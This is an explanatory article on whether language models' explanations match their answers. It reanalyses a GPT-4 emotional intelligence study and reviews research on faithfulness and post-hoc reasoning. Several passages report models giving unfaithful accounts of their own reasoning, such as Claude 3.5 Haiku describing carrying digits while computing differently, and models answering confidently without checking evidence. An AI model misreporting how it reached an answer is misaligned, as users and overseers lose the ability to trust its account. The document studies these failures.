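# Whether language models' explanations match their answers: right answers with poor reasons and wrong answers with incoherent ones

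## What does it mean for an answer and its explanation to match?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A user can ask a chatbot a question and then ask why it gave that answer. The reply is an explanation, which here means text that gives reasons for an answer, whether a model or a person wrote it.

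Good answers often come with good explanations, and bad answers with bad ones. But a model can also pick the correct option on a test and justify it with nonsense, or defend a mistake in clear, orderly prose. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* (Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues, 2024) reported something like both mismatches. Right answers came with explanations of every quality, while wrong answers came only with meaningless explanations or with explicit logic. Interpreting this finding takes some knowledge of how a model comes to write an explanation, and some care with the word "quality", which covers several different things.

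### How a model writes an answer and a reason

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a language model writes text as a loop. The software splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once the software adds "Charles", "Darwin" becomes likely. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that ends the reply.

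A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the tokens before it. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "(A)" and the user then asks why, the model generates an after-the-fact explanation from a text that contains the question, the "(A)" and the request for reasons. Every word of the explanation can depend on "(A)", but none can change it. The generation process has no separate step for looking up how the model arrived at "(A)".

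In a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the model writes its working before its answer, so the answer can depend on the working. In a post-hoc explanation, the model answers first. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, distinguish the two by this order. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, call the answer-first order "predict-then-explain" and the working-first order "explain-then-predict".

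In 2022 researchers had to show a model worked examples to get it to write a trace. Developers now train models to write one by default, as Jurafsky and Martin note. A current chatbot may produce a trace, then an answer, then an explanation if someone asks for one. Whether the explanation can draw on the trace depends on the product. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a documentation page that covers GPT-5.5, shows a conversation in which questions and answers carry over to the next turn but the trace does not. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes Claude models that can keep earlier traces in context if the developer's code sends them back. So a user who asks "why?" may get reasons that the model wrote without access to its trace. Users seldom see the raw trace either. With o3 and o4-mini, they get only a summary, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses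 API*. Anthropic hides the trace on Claude 5 and later models unless a developer asks for a summarized version.

Even when a model writes its trace before its answer, it may have computed the answer first. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, read the internal activity of five small models just before the trace began and tried to predict the final answer from it. Their predictions scored above 0.9 on most tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logic puzzles, where writing out the steps improved the models' accuracy most. The largest of the five models has nine billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

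### Five ways for an explanation to go wrong

A metal spoon and a wooden spoon stand in the same pot of hot soup. Which handle gets hot first: (A) the metal one, (B) the wooden one, or (C) both at the same time? The correct answer is (A). The five replies below are invented, and each has a different fault.

| Fault | Answer | Explanation | Structured? | Coherent? | Sound? | Supporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
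| Unstructured | A | "Because it is made of metal." | no | yes | yes, once the reader fills the gap | yes |
| Incoherent | A | "The spoons are equally long, and the metal one is shorter. Metal carries heat faster than wood, so its handle gets hot first." | yes | no | no | yes |
| Unsound | A | "Metal is heavier than wood, and heavy things always heat up faster, so the metal handle gets hot first." | yes | yes | no | yes |
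| Not supporting | B | "Metal carries heat faster than wood, so the metal handle gets hot first." | yes, but for A | yes | yes, as an argument for A | no |
| Unfaithful | A | "Metal carries heat faster than wood, so the metal handle gets hot first." | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A **structured** explanation spells out the link between the facts of the case and the answer. "Because it is made of metal" leaves the link out, though most people would accept it. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) gives the everyday example of a man who wears shorts "because he is in Malta", where the listener infers that the weather is warm. A grader who marks down such a reply is measuring how much the speaker spelled out, not whether the reply is true.

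An **incoherent** explanation contradicts itself or is irrelevant to the answer. The reply about the length of the spoons contradicts itself, while "Soup is a popular dish" would be irrelevant.

A **sound** explanation has true premises and steps that follow. The reply about heavy things reads well but has a false premise, and real cases look much like it. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two models of the Qwen family on one medical exam question. Both wrote confident explanations of the same length and form, but they differed on one anatomical fact, which determined which model got the answer right.

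An explanation is **supporting** if, assuming it is true, it favours the answer given. Ye and Durrett found a case where the explanation from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, did not support its answer. Asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the model correctly copied their birth years from the passage, 1835 and 1808, but answered Atzerodt, even though those years make Johnson older.

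An explanation is **faithful** if it names what actually produced the answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The last two replies in the table use the same words. One fails because the model chose (B). A reader could find no fault in the text of the other, but suppose the model chose (A) only because (A) had been correct on the previous ten questions. The remark about heat would then be true but would have played no part in the choice. "I chose (A) because it was right the last ten times" would be a faithful explanation, even though it is a bad argument.

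An explanation can be sound but unfaithful, meaning that it correctly justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model reached it. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Kunz and Kuhlmann imagine the opposite case, in which someone works out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 as 11, "because 0.5+0.5=1 and 1+10=11". The person reports their working honestly, but the working is wrong because multiplication comes first and the result is 5.5.

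The properties are not fully independent. An incoherent explanation is never sound, because contradictory premises cannot all be true and nothing about the answer follows from an irrelevant premise. More importantly, if an explanation is sound and supports the answer given, the answer is right, because true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a false conclusion.

Researchers classify explanations in different ways. Cox and colleagues sort reasoning traces by whether all the premises are true and whether the answer follows from them. Neither test measures faithfulness. They call it "confabulation" when the answer follows from a false premise, and "non-entailment" when the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow. The heavy-things reply is an example of confabulation, and the reply that chose (B) is an example of non-entailment.

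### Right or wrong, good or poor

An answer can be right or wrong, and its explanation can be good or poor, so there are four combinations. Here, an answer is right if it agrees with the answer key, the list of answers that a test counts as correct.

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | right for the right reasons | right for the wrong reasons |
| **Wrong answer** | well-argued error | plain error |

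What belongs in the lower left cell depends on what "good" means. If it means sound and supporting, the cell must be empty, unless the answer key is mistaken or the question is one of judgment, where good reasons make an answer likely without guaranteeing it. If "good" means structured and coherent, the cell can contain many cases. The mistaken medical explanation in *From Small to Large* is a well-argued error under this looser definition and simply an error under the stricter one. Vzorin and colleagues graded GPT-4's explanations by how clearly each set out a logical link, so their "explicit logic" label describes structure and doesn't establish whether the logic was good.

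The upper right cell has a similar problem, because "right for the wrong reasons" strictly fits only a correct answer with unsound reasoning. "Because it is made of metal" is a thin reason, but calling it wrong would be harsh.

Recent experiments show that the quality of a model's explanations can change while the accuracy of its answers stays the same, and vice versa. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions of technical terms. GPT-5.2 caught 96.1 percent of them with its reasoning mode on and 96.2 percent with it off. With the mode on, its reasoning was almost always correct, but with it off, some of its correct verdicts rested on faulty assumptions. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage.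 The passage cut the share of correct answers from 62 to 49 percent, but the explanations kept their form and coherence.

A single solution can also be good in some respects and poor in others. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) scored each step of worked mathematics problems for relevance, coherence and correctness. Some solutions that reached the right answer still contained several incorrect steps. In solutions that reached a wrong answer, the steps scored higher on average for relevance and coherence than for correctness. A test in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) creates mismatches on purpose by having a model give a correct answer with a false explanation, then checks whether a model acting as judge detects them.

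### Two frequencies that are easy to confuse

The share of right answers that have poor explanations is different from the share of poor explanations that accompany right answers. Both count the same cases, but the first is a fraction of all right answers and the second is a fraction of all poor explanations. Invented figures for two models, each answering 1,000 questions, show how much the two shares can differ.

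| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, good explanation | 810 | 180 |
| Right answer, poor explanation | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong answer, good explanation | 40 | 320 |
| Wrong answer, poor explanation | 60 | 480 |
| Share of right answers with a poor explanation | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Share of poor explanations with a right answer | 90 of 150 (60%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |

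Both models explain one right answer in ten poorly, and both explain six wrong answers in ten poorly. They differ only in how often they are right. For the strong model most poor explanations nevertheless sit beside right answers, simply because it gives so few wrong ones. The rule that connects the two figures is Bayes' theorem:

P(right | poor) = P(poor | right) × P(right) / P(poor)

This is 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.15 = 0.60 for the strong model and 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.04 for the weak one.

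A poor explanation is still a warning in both cases, raising the chance of a wrong answer from 10 to 40 percent for the strong model and from 80 to 96 percent for the weak one. But rejecting every poorly explained answer from the strong model would reject more right answers than wrong ones. The gap also appears in real data. In the small sample of Vzorin and colleagues, 5 of the 19 right answers had meaningless explanations, and those 5 made up more than half of the 9 meaningless explanations.

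### Why people study the match

Readers use explanations to judge answers. A patient or lawyer who cannot check an answer directly may instead check whether the reasons hold up. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) warn in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that people rely too much on reasons that sound logical, even when those reasons contain false claims.

Some properties of an explanation indicate whether the answer is right much better than others. Ye and Durrett gave InstructGPT a simple reading task and had it answer first and explain second. Its explanations supported its answers 95 percent of the time, but only 55 percent of the answers were right, so support was nearly useless as a sign of correctness. Whether the explanation stuck to the facts in the passage was a much better sign, matching whether the answer was right in about 90 percent of cases. InstructGPT is long obsolete, but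 the reason for the contrast is general. If a model's explanations nearly always support its answers, they will support its wrong answers too.

Researchers, and anyone else who has to predict a model's behavior, want to infer from an explanation how the model reached its answer. A sound explanation helps them do this only if it is also faithful. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to apply the same reasoning to pork belly, but when asked whether that is hard to find in Casablanca, it said no.

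## What did the GPT-4 study find, and how much can 25 explanations show?

Psychologists who treat emotional intelligence as an ability define it as skill at reasoning about emotions, which includes reading them, knowing how they arise and change, and managing them. Vzorin and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, a standard test of this ability and asked it to explain some of its answers. They hypothesized that a language model's mechanisms are less integrated than a person's, so the process that picks an answer and the process that words the explanation could have different origins. If so, a right answer could come with a wrong explanation.

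### The test and the scores

The Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) has eight sections, lettered A to H. The researchers used the Russian version because models have less Russian text to train on, so the answers were less likely to be in GPT-4's training data. They dropped sections A and E, which rely on pictures that GPT-4 could not yet handle well. The six remaining sections are verbal and measure three abilities. Sections B and F test using emotions in thinking, such as knowing which feelings help with a certain activity. Sections C and G test understanding how one feeling turns into another (C) and how feelings blend (G). Sections D and H test managing one's own emotions and other people's.

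The researchers typed each question into ChatGPT three times, using a new chat each time so that GPT-4 could not draw on its earlier answers. If it offered two answers, they told it to pick one. They scored the three sets of answers as three separate sittings of the test. People average 100 on each scale, with a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds score between 85 and 115.

| Scale | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
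|---|---|---|---|
| Using emotions to facilitate thought (B, F) | 85 | 86 | 88 |
| Understanding emotions (C, G) | 124 | 128 | 117 |
| Managing emotions (D, H) | 108 | 103 | 110 |
| Understanding and managing combined | 122 | 121 | 118 |

GPT-4 scored well above the human average on understanding emotions, close to it on managing them, and about one standard deviation below it on using them. Its answers were fairly stable across three runs. At least one of the three answers differed on 22 percent of the questions. Most of the instability was in sections B and F, where the figure was 40 percent. The results for section H are inconsistent, because Vzorin and colleagues report that no answer in it changed between runs, yet its score went from 106 to 101 and back to 106.

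The researchers collected only 25 explanations, 13 from section C and 12 from section G. They asked for them only in the third run, after GPT-4 had answered, so these are after-the-fact explanations. That run was GPT-4's worst on understanding emotions, mainly because its section G score fell to 110, from 120 and 123 in the earlier runs. Section C must contain more than 13 questions, because GPT-4's answers varied on 10 percent of them, and no whole number of questions out of 13 comes to 10 percent. The researchers do not explain in the article how they arrived at those 13.

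### Four kinds of explanation

Two experts with degrees in psychology read the explanations and agreed on four categories. Each then sorted all 25 explanations independently. They treated the categories as a scale of rationality, from meaningless sentences up to explicit logic. The examples below are shortened from the article.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless sentences | The text does not clarify why GPT-4 chose the answer. | Maria feels shame and then worthlessness. What next? "Ashamed", because the word best describes her state after feeling ashamed and worthless. |
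| Relation declaration | The text asserts a link between a feeling and an event but gives no cause and effect. | Nicholas grew happier as he thought about the good he could do, because helping others brings deep satisfaction. |
| Implicit logic | The reasoning works, but the text leaves a step out. | Natalia recovered from a shock and saw a way to benefit from it. She turned to "thought", meaning that she began to plan. |
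| Explicit logic | The text spells out the logical link. | Tatiana was irritated when a colleague took out a loan for his own purposes. He did it again, so her irritation grew, because he kept violating her expectations. |

The category names are stronger than their definitions. The "meaningless" explanation about Maria is grammatical and on topic, but it is circular because it offers a restatement of the question as a reason. It is incoherent only in the weak sense that nothing in it helps to choose between "ashamed" and the other options, such as "depressed".

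The explicit-logic example about Tatiana is well structured but weakly reasoned. GPT-4 rejected anger and the other options because the question had not mentioned them, which is a poor reason when the question asks which feeling comes next. The experts still placed the explanation in the top category because it states a rule (the same act produces the same feeling) and applies it.

### What the counts show

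The main result is a table of eight numbers. Its bottom row, which the article does not include, gives the share of answers in each category that were right.

| | Meaningless sentences | Relation declaration | Implicit logic | Explicit logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Share right | 56% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 76% |

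GPT-4's right answers came with all sorts of explanations, and its wrong answers did not all come with nonsense. Two of the six wrong answers (33 percent) came with explicit logic, the category the experts ranked highest, compared with 4 of the 19 right answers (21 percent). Most of the nonsensical explanations accompanied right answers, so a nonsensical explanation doesn't mean the answer is wrong. Someone who trusted GPT-4 only when it spelled out its logic would have been right 67 percent of the time, which is worse than always trusting it.

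The researchers counted an answer as right only if it was the most correct option, so "wrong" in this table covers every other choice. The MSCEIT normally gives partial credit, so some of the six wrong answers may have been second-best choices that would have earned points.

Vzorin and colleagues add that whenever GPT-4 explained a right answer with explicit logic, it gave the same answer in all three runs, while only half of the answers with meaningless explanations stayed the same. If this held up, it would usefully link poor explanations to unstable answers. But the sample sizes they give, two and four, match the table's counts for wrong answers, not right ones. Either way, the claim rests on only a few cases.

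### Could chance alone produce this table?

If the kind of explanation had nothing to do with whether the answer was right, the explanations for the six wrong answers would be like six cards dealt at random from a deck of 25. Fisher's exact test counts every possible deal to calculate how often one would be at least as lopsided as the real data.

Nine of the 25 cards have meaningless explanations and 16 do not. There are 177,100 ways to choose six cards from 25. Of these, C(9, *k*) × C(16, 6 − *k*) include exactly *k* of the nine, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

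| Meaningless cards among the six | Number of deals | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,008 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 39,312 | 22.2% |
| 2 | 65,520 | 37.0% |
| 3 | 47,040 | 26.6% |
| 4 (the actual result) | 15,120 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 2,016 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 84 | 0.05% |

The two-sided p-value is the total probability of all outcomes no more likely than the actual one. Here those are the deals with four, five or six meaningless cards, or with none. They make up 25,228 of the 177,100 possible deals, so p is about 0.14. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if p is below 0.05. Meaningless explanations were more common with wrong answers than with right ones (67 percent against 26 percent), but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven.

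The two zeros in the table look more impressive. None of the ten explanations in the middle categories, relation declaration and implicit logic, belongs to a wrong answer. By chance, we would expect 2.4 of the six wrong answers to fall there. Of the 177,100 ways to distribute six wrong answers among 25 explanations, C(15, 6) = 5,005, or 2.8 percent, put none in the middle categories. Another 3,990 put five or six there, which is even less likely, so the two-sided p is about 0.051.

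That p-value is on the border of significance, but the calculation makes the result look stronger than it is. The reason to group the two middle categories is that they turned out to be empty, which nobody had predicted. There are seven ways to split four categories into two groups, and this one gives the smallest p-value. A common rough correction multiplies the p-value by the number of possible comparisons, which gives 0.36. Testing the whole table with all four categories kept separate avoids having to choose a grouping, and counting the deals in the same way then gives a p-value of about 0.16.

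None of the six wrong answers came with an explanation from the middle categories, but six answers are too few to rule out that such explanations are common among errors. Even if 39 percent of all GPT-4's wrong answers had them, a sample of six wrong answers would include no such explanations about one time in twenty, because 0.61 to the sixth power is roughly 0.05.

These results don't show that explanations and correctness are unrelated, because a sample this small would miss many real differences. The researchers regard the results as support for their initial hypothesis that answers and explanations originate differently. But if the two were wholly independent, right and wrong answers should come with the same mix of explanations, and the empty cells would then count against the hypothesis. Apart from those cells, the study only failed to find a link in 25 cases. The researchers also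 cite GPT-4's uneven scores across the three abilities, but a model could be good at one ability and bad at another whether or not its explanations and answers shared an origin.

### How many explanations would settle it?

The answer depends on how big the real difference is. The estimates below use the conventional significance threshold of 0.05 and 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. They assume that the model keeps making errors at the 24 percent rate seen here and that each explanation belongs to a different question.

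| Aim | Wrong answers needed | Explanations in all |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a gap in meaningless explanations as large as the one observed (67% against 26%) | 18 | about 75 |
| Detect a gap half that size (45% against 25%) | 63 | about 260 |
| Show that fewer than 5% of wrong answers have middle-category explanations, if none appear | 59 | about 250 |

The top row is optimistic because a striking result from a tiny sample tends to exaggerate the true difference, so the middle row is a safer guide. A study ten times the size of this one would be large enough and would take a modest amount of work.

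The task is harder with better models because they give fewer wrong answers to study. If a model gets only one question in twenty wrong, detecting the gap between 45 and 25 percent takes nearly a thousand questions. Researchers who want to study current models' explanations of wrong answers therefore need very long or very hard tests.

### How the experts coded the texts

The experts also derived their four categories from the same 25 texts they then sorted, a problem that a larger sample alone would not fix. Researchers often do this in exploratory work, but it guarantees that the categories fit those texts. Another set of explanations might not fall into the same four groups, or might leave different ones empty. The usual remedy is to define the categories using one set of texts and count how often they occur in another.

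The coders may also have known which answers were right, as Vzorin and colleagues do not state whether they hid this. A person who knows that an answer is wrong may find its explanation less meaningful than the same words beside a right answer. Hiding the answer key would only partly solve this, because each explanation names the option GPT-4 chose, and a psychologist will usually have an opinion about that option.

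The researchers report a Kendall's W of 0.971 for the agreement between the two experts, where 1 is the maximum. W measures how closely raters agree on the order of a set of items, not whether they give the items the same labels. It barely changes when two raters put an item in neighboring categories. With two raters, W equals (1 + *r*) / 2, where *r* is the correlation between their rankings, so unrelated rankings would score 0.5, not 0.

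The experts gave different labels to 4 of the 25 explanations, which is 84 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be roughly 0.78 if both experts used the categories about as often as the published totals suggest. This agreement is respectable, but the main finding is unusually sensitive to small labeling errors. All four disagreements were between neighboring categories on the scale, such as meaningless sentences and relation declaration. If one of the four wrong answers labeled meaningless moved up one step, relation declaration would gain its first wrong answer and the p-value for the middle categories would rise from 0.05 to 0.18. The article does not report how the experts settled their disagreements or whether any of them involved a wrong answer.

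### Who decides which answers are right?

The MSCEIT's answers can't be checked the way a mathematics problem's can, and its scoring has been contentious from the beginning. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) write that when they began developing their test, they argued that emotional expressions and language had evolved, so the general opinion of test-takers could decide which answers were correct. Critics objected that popular opinion might fail to identify people with exceptional insight. The test's creators therefore recommended using expert opinion to score the original MSCEIT. Each expert separately marked the answers they thought correct. If 81 percent of the experts chose an option, a test-taker who chose it earned 0.81 points. According to *Emotional intelligence and academic performance in first and final year medical students*,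 the key based on popular opinion came from a sample of 5,000 people and the expert key from 21 specialists.

Both methods define the correct answer as the one most of a certain group would choose. Vzorin and colleagues note that most tests of this ability take their correct answers from the average answers of human participants. They scored GPT-4 against Russian norms, but they do not specify which kind of answer key they used to judge its answers right or wrong.

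In *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014) analyzed the answers of 729 people in French-speaking Belgium, item by item. On 12 of the 141 items, the expert key and the popular key were unrelated or even opposed. On several items, the people who picked the experts' favorite answer were not those with the highest overall ability. They point out that the best response often depends on a person's aim. Suppressing anger at a supervisor's criticism works well for someone who wants to stay on good terms with the boss, but less well for someone who wants to keep their self-esteem.

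These results don't invalidate the whole test. Fiori and colleagues found that the two keys agree almost perfectly on section scores, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. The 12 items that fitted their statistical model badly were nearly all in the picture sections, and none were in C or G. But a few doubtful items matter much less in a total score than in a table with six wrong answers. If one of the two wrong answers with explicit logic was a defensible reading of the situation, half of the evidence for well-argued errors disappears.

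There is some reason to worry about sections C and G in particular, because Vzorin and colleagues acknowledge that Russian test-takers did not reach top results in them. They first blamed the translation, but they now suspect a cultural difference because a similar Russian test also proved unreliable in its sections on complex emotions. *The test of emotional intelligence* (2019) describes a Russian-language test meant to reduce such cultural differences in testing outside America. GPT-4 learned mostly from English text, so it may have lost points by giving answers that suit American ideas about emotion under a Russian key, or answers that suit Russian ideas under an American one.

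The creators of the MSCEIT have since changed their approach. For the 2025 revision, Mayer and colleagues gave eight psychologists scoring manuals of 12 to 22 pages that summarized research on emotion. The psychologists judged each of 159 draft items and then discussed their disagreements. They threw out six items, and Mayer and colleagues describe the rest as having clear answers. An explanation for a wrong answer on the revised test would be easier to interpret, because experts have at least checked that the question has a defensible answer.

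### The researchers' own account of the errors

Vzorin and colleagues propose a cause of error for each of the two kinds of explanation they found with wrong answers. A person may lack a rational grasp of the situation and fall back on biases or half-formed ideas, which would correspond to meaningless sentences. Or a person may reason clearly from unusual or hidden criteria, which would correspond to explicit logic. The researchers also see a similarity to the way children explain mental states.

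The idea is attractive because it treats the two explicit-logic errors as a different kind of mistake rather than as noise. If hidden criteria drive some errors, the model should apply the same criteria to similar questions and make similar mistakes. The researchers did not test this, and could not have with only two such errors. A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, since a sensible argument for an answer wrongly marked incorrect would look just like unconventional logic.

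The researchers call their analysis of explanations a case study with "limited explanatory power", because it covers only one of three runs. They also note that GPT-4 was more proficient in English than in Russian and might have done better in English, and that using separate chats made the test unlike one taken by people, who remember earlier questions. Elsewhere they suggest that the high reliability of the answers means the results can be generalized more broadly. That applies at most to the scores, because GPT-4 explained each answer only once and nobody knows whether it would have given the same kind of explanation the next day.

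### What newer tests of emotional intelligence measure

Models now do much better than people on several emotional intelligence tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81 percent correct. People had averaged 56 percent in the studies that first validated the tests, some of which used student samples. Every model beat the human average by more than one standard deviation, and ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 beat it by more than two.

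The answer keys for these tests have a better basis than popular opinion, but they could still be wrong. One of the five tests uses expert judgment. The others derive the correct answer from theories, such as the theory that each emotion follows from a particular way of appraising a situation. That theory predicts relief when an unpleasant supervisor leaves, so "relief" is the correct answer. Mayer and colleagues object to theory-based keys because no single theory is accepted by everyone and psychological theories fit the evidence imperfectly.

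Schlegel and colleagues told the models to choose the correct option and recorded how many they got right. They did not score any reasons, so their study provides limited evidence about whether explanations match answers. The models tended to succeed on the items that people also found easy (a correlation of 0.46 across 105 items), and item difficulty may affect explanations as well as answers.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a harder test, FACET, in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. It has 480 items in English and Chinese, and they tried it on nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one task a character's words hide what they feel, and the model has to pick the hidden emotion from a list of 62. In English no model got more than 38 percent of these right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average across all the tasks with a fixed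 answer, scoring 64 percent in Chinese.

FACET also has open conversations, in which a model has to comfort or advise someone. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5 was one of the best models at naming emotions but came last of nine in the Chinese conversations and eighth in the English ones, often because it offered lists of solutions to people who wanted sympathy. This gap between naming a feeling and responding to it is different from a gap between an answer and its explanation. On the tasks with a fixed answer, Lv and colleagues checked only whether the model's choice matched the experts' label, and they describe no scoring of reasons.

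This is a missed opportunity, because FACET has enough wrong answers for a proper test and the GPT-4 study did not. GPT-5 averaged 54 percent on the 300 English items with fixed answers, which leaves around 140 wrong answers, more than twice the number needed to detect even the smaller gap estimated above. Anyone with access to the items could ask a model for its reasons and complete the test within days. No one appears to have done this with GPT-5 or any later model, so the 2024 pattern remains untested on emotional questions.

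Such a test would still have the problem with answer keys. One FACET item casts the reader as a best man who saw the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party but doesn't know what the couple have agreed. The day before the wedding, the bride asks whether he has noticed anything. The correct answer is to advise her to postpone the ceremony if serious doubts persist, and suggesting that she talk to the groom directly counts as wrong. Many thoughtful people would suggest that, and a model that did so could defend its choice with explicit logic that few readers would fault. Its response would appear as a well-argued error in a table like the one for GPT-4.

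### Coding explanations by the thousand

Sorting explanations by hand is slow, which is one reason small samples are common. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, show how to do it on a larger scale. They collected about 26,000 explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 24,000 of them, and seven people wrote the rest. The questions covered four tasks: picking the most likely continuation of a story, naming logical fallacies, reading comprehension, and grading essays by learners of English. The researchers kept the explanations of wrong answers to compare them with those of right ones.

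Their method differs from that of the GPT-4 study in one important way. They took their criteria from earlier research on explanation and education and did not derive them from the texts they were about to grade. A rater works through a series of yes-or-no questions:

1. Does the text state a choice and give a reason for it? If so, it is at least a "commentary".
2. Is it grammatical, concise, coherent, appropriate, well connected and well worded? If it fails on any of these, the rater records a bad commentary and stops.
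3. Does it also offer evidence? Then it is a "justification", and a good one if the evidence is plausible.
4. Does it add emotional appeals or qualifying words that aim to persuade? Then it is an "argument", and a good one if its stance is clear.

This separates what an explanation contains from how well it is written, whereas the four categories of the GPT-4 study combine the two. A circular explanation and a thin one would therefore get different marks.

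Two expert raters graded 920 explanations. Their agreement on the type of explanation was 0.86, on a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Of the six models, GPT-4o matched the human raters best, so it became the third rater and graded another 4,140 explanations alone. In total, the human raters and GPT-4o graded about 5,000 of the 26,000 explanations in the collection.

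Galvan-Sosa and colleagues found that in three of the four tasks, lower accuracy went with the simplest type of explanation. Models and people tended to write a bare commentary when they were wrong and a justification with evidence when they were right. This seems to conflict with the GPT-4 table, where plain but meaningful explanations appeared only with right answers. The categories don't match exactly, but "relation declaration" is close to a reason without evidence, and Galvan-Sosa and colleagues found that explanations of that sort tended to accompany wrong answers.

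The fallacy task showed the opposite pattern. When the models were wrong, they tended to write full arguments, the richest type of explanation, while people who were wrong wrote commentaries. The researchers suspect that the task itself is the cause, because a passage can contain more than one fallacy and so more than one label can be defended. If they are right, the answer key may again be part of the reason that elaborate explanations accompanied "wrong" answers.

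This evidence is better than 25 explanations from one model, but it also has limits. The comparison of types with accuracy uses the 920 explanations that all three raters graded, which cover only 80 questions, 20 per task. Many explanations of the same question are not independent, because a confusing question can mislead several models at once. The trend describes averages and is not the result of a significance test. The models also date from 2024.

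Few explanations of any type counted as bad. The models' bad explanations were usually too wordy, for instance repeating details from the question, while people's usually had poor coherence. An overall quality score would have hidden this difference, and the fact that the models' typical fault has little to do with logic.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues caution that a poor explanation may reflect poor communication rather than poor reasoning. They also left out criteria about a model's inner workings, which they considered too specialized for a general rubric, so their marks do not measure faithfulness.

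## How often are models right for the wrong reasons?

Five of GPT-4's 19 right answers on the emotional intelligence test came with meaningless explanations. Any multiple-choice test will produce some right answers without good reasons, because a model can guess. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how many.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. It gets a share *p* right through knowledge and another (1 − *p*)/*k* right through luck. Guesses then make up this share of its right answers:

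((1 − *p*)/*k*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*)

If a model knows the answers to 60 percent of five-option multiple-choice questions and guesses at random on the rest, it gets another 8 percent of the questions right by luck. Guesses then make up 8 of every 68 right answers, or about 12 percent. On true-or-false questions, it gets another 20 percent right by luck, so guesses make up 20 of every 80 right answers, or 25 percent.

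A model can also be right by luck when a question isn't multiple choice. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) sorted the answers in a standard set of mathematics problems by their form. About 24 percent were small whole numbers. For those problems, a random small whole number would be right 4.76 percent of the time, the same as a random guess on a multiple-choice question with 21 options.

| Share of answers the model knows | True or false | Five options | Small whole number |
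|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 32% | 10% |
| 60% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

We can't observe *p* directly, but we can estimate the number of lucky guesses from the number of wrong answers. A random guess among *k* options is wrong *k* − 1 times as often as it is right, so dividing the number of wrong answers by *k* − 1 gives the expected number of lucky guesses. GPT-4 gave six wrong answers in the emotional intelligence study. If each question had five options, we would expect 1.5 lucky guesses among its 19 right answers, which is too few to account for all five meaningless explanations.

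This estimate assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out three of the five options will guess right more often than the formula predicts. If a model gives wrong answers because of a firm misconception, those answers aren't guesses, and the formula overestimates how many of its right answers were lucky.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes an experiment that exposes lucky guesses. Two models answered questions with a missing fact, which they could look up with a tool. Each question had two versions that looked identical until the model checked, and any answer that was right in one version was wrong in the other. In 64 cases where the models needed to check, they gave a definite answer without enough evidence 21 times. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right, about the even split that the design makes likely, so a test that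 scored only answers would have given the models credit for eleven answers they lacked the evidence to give.

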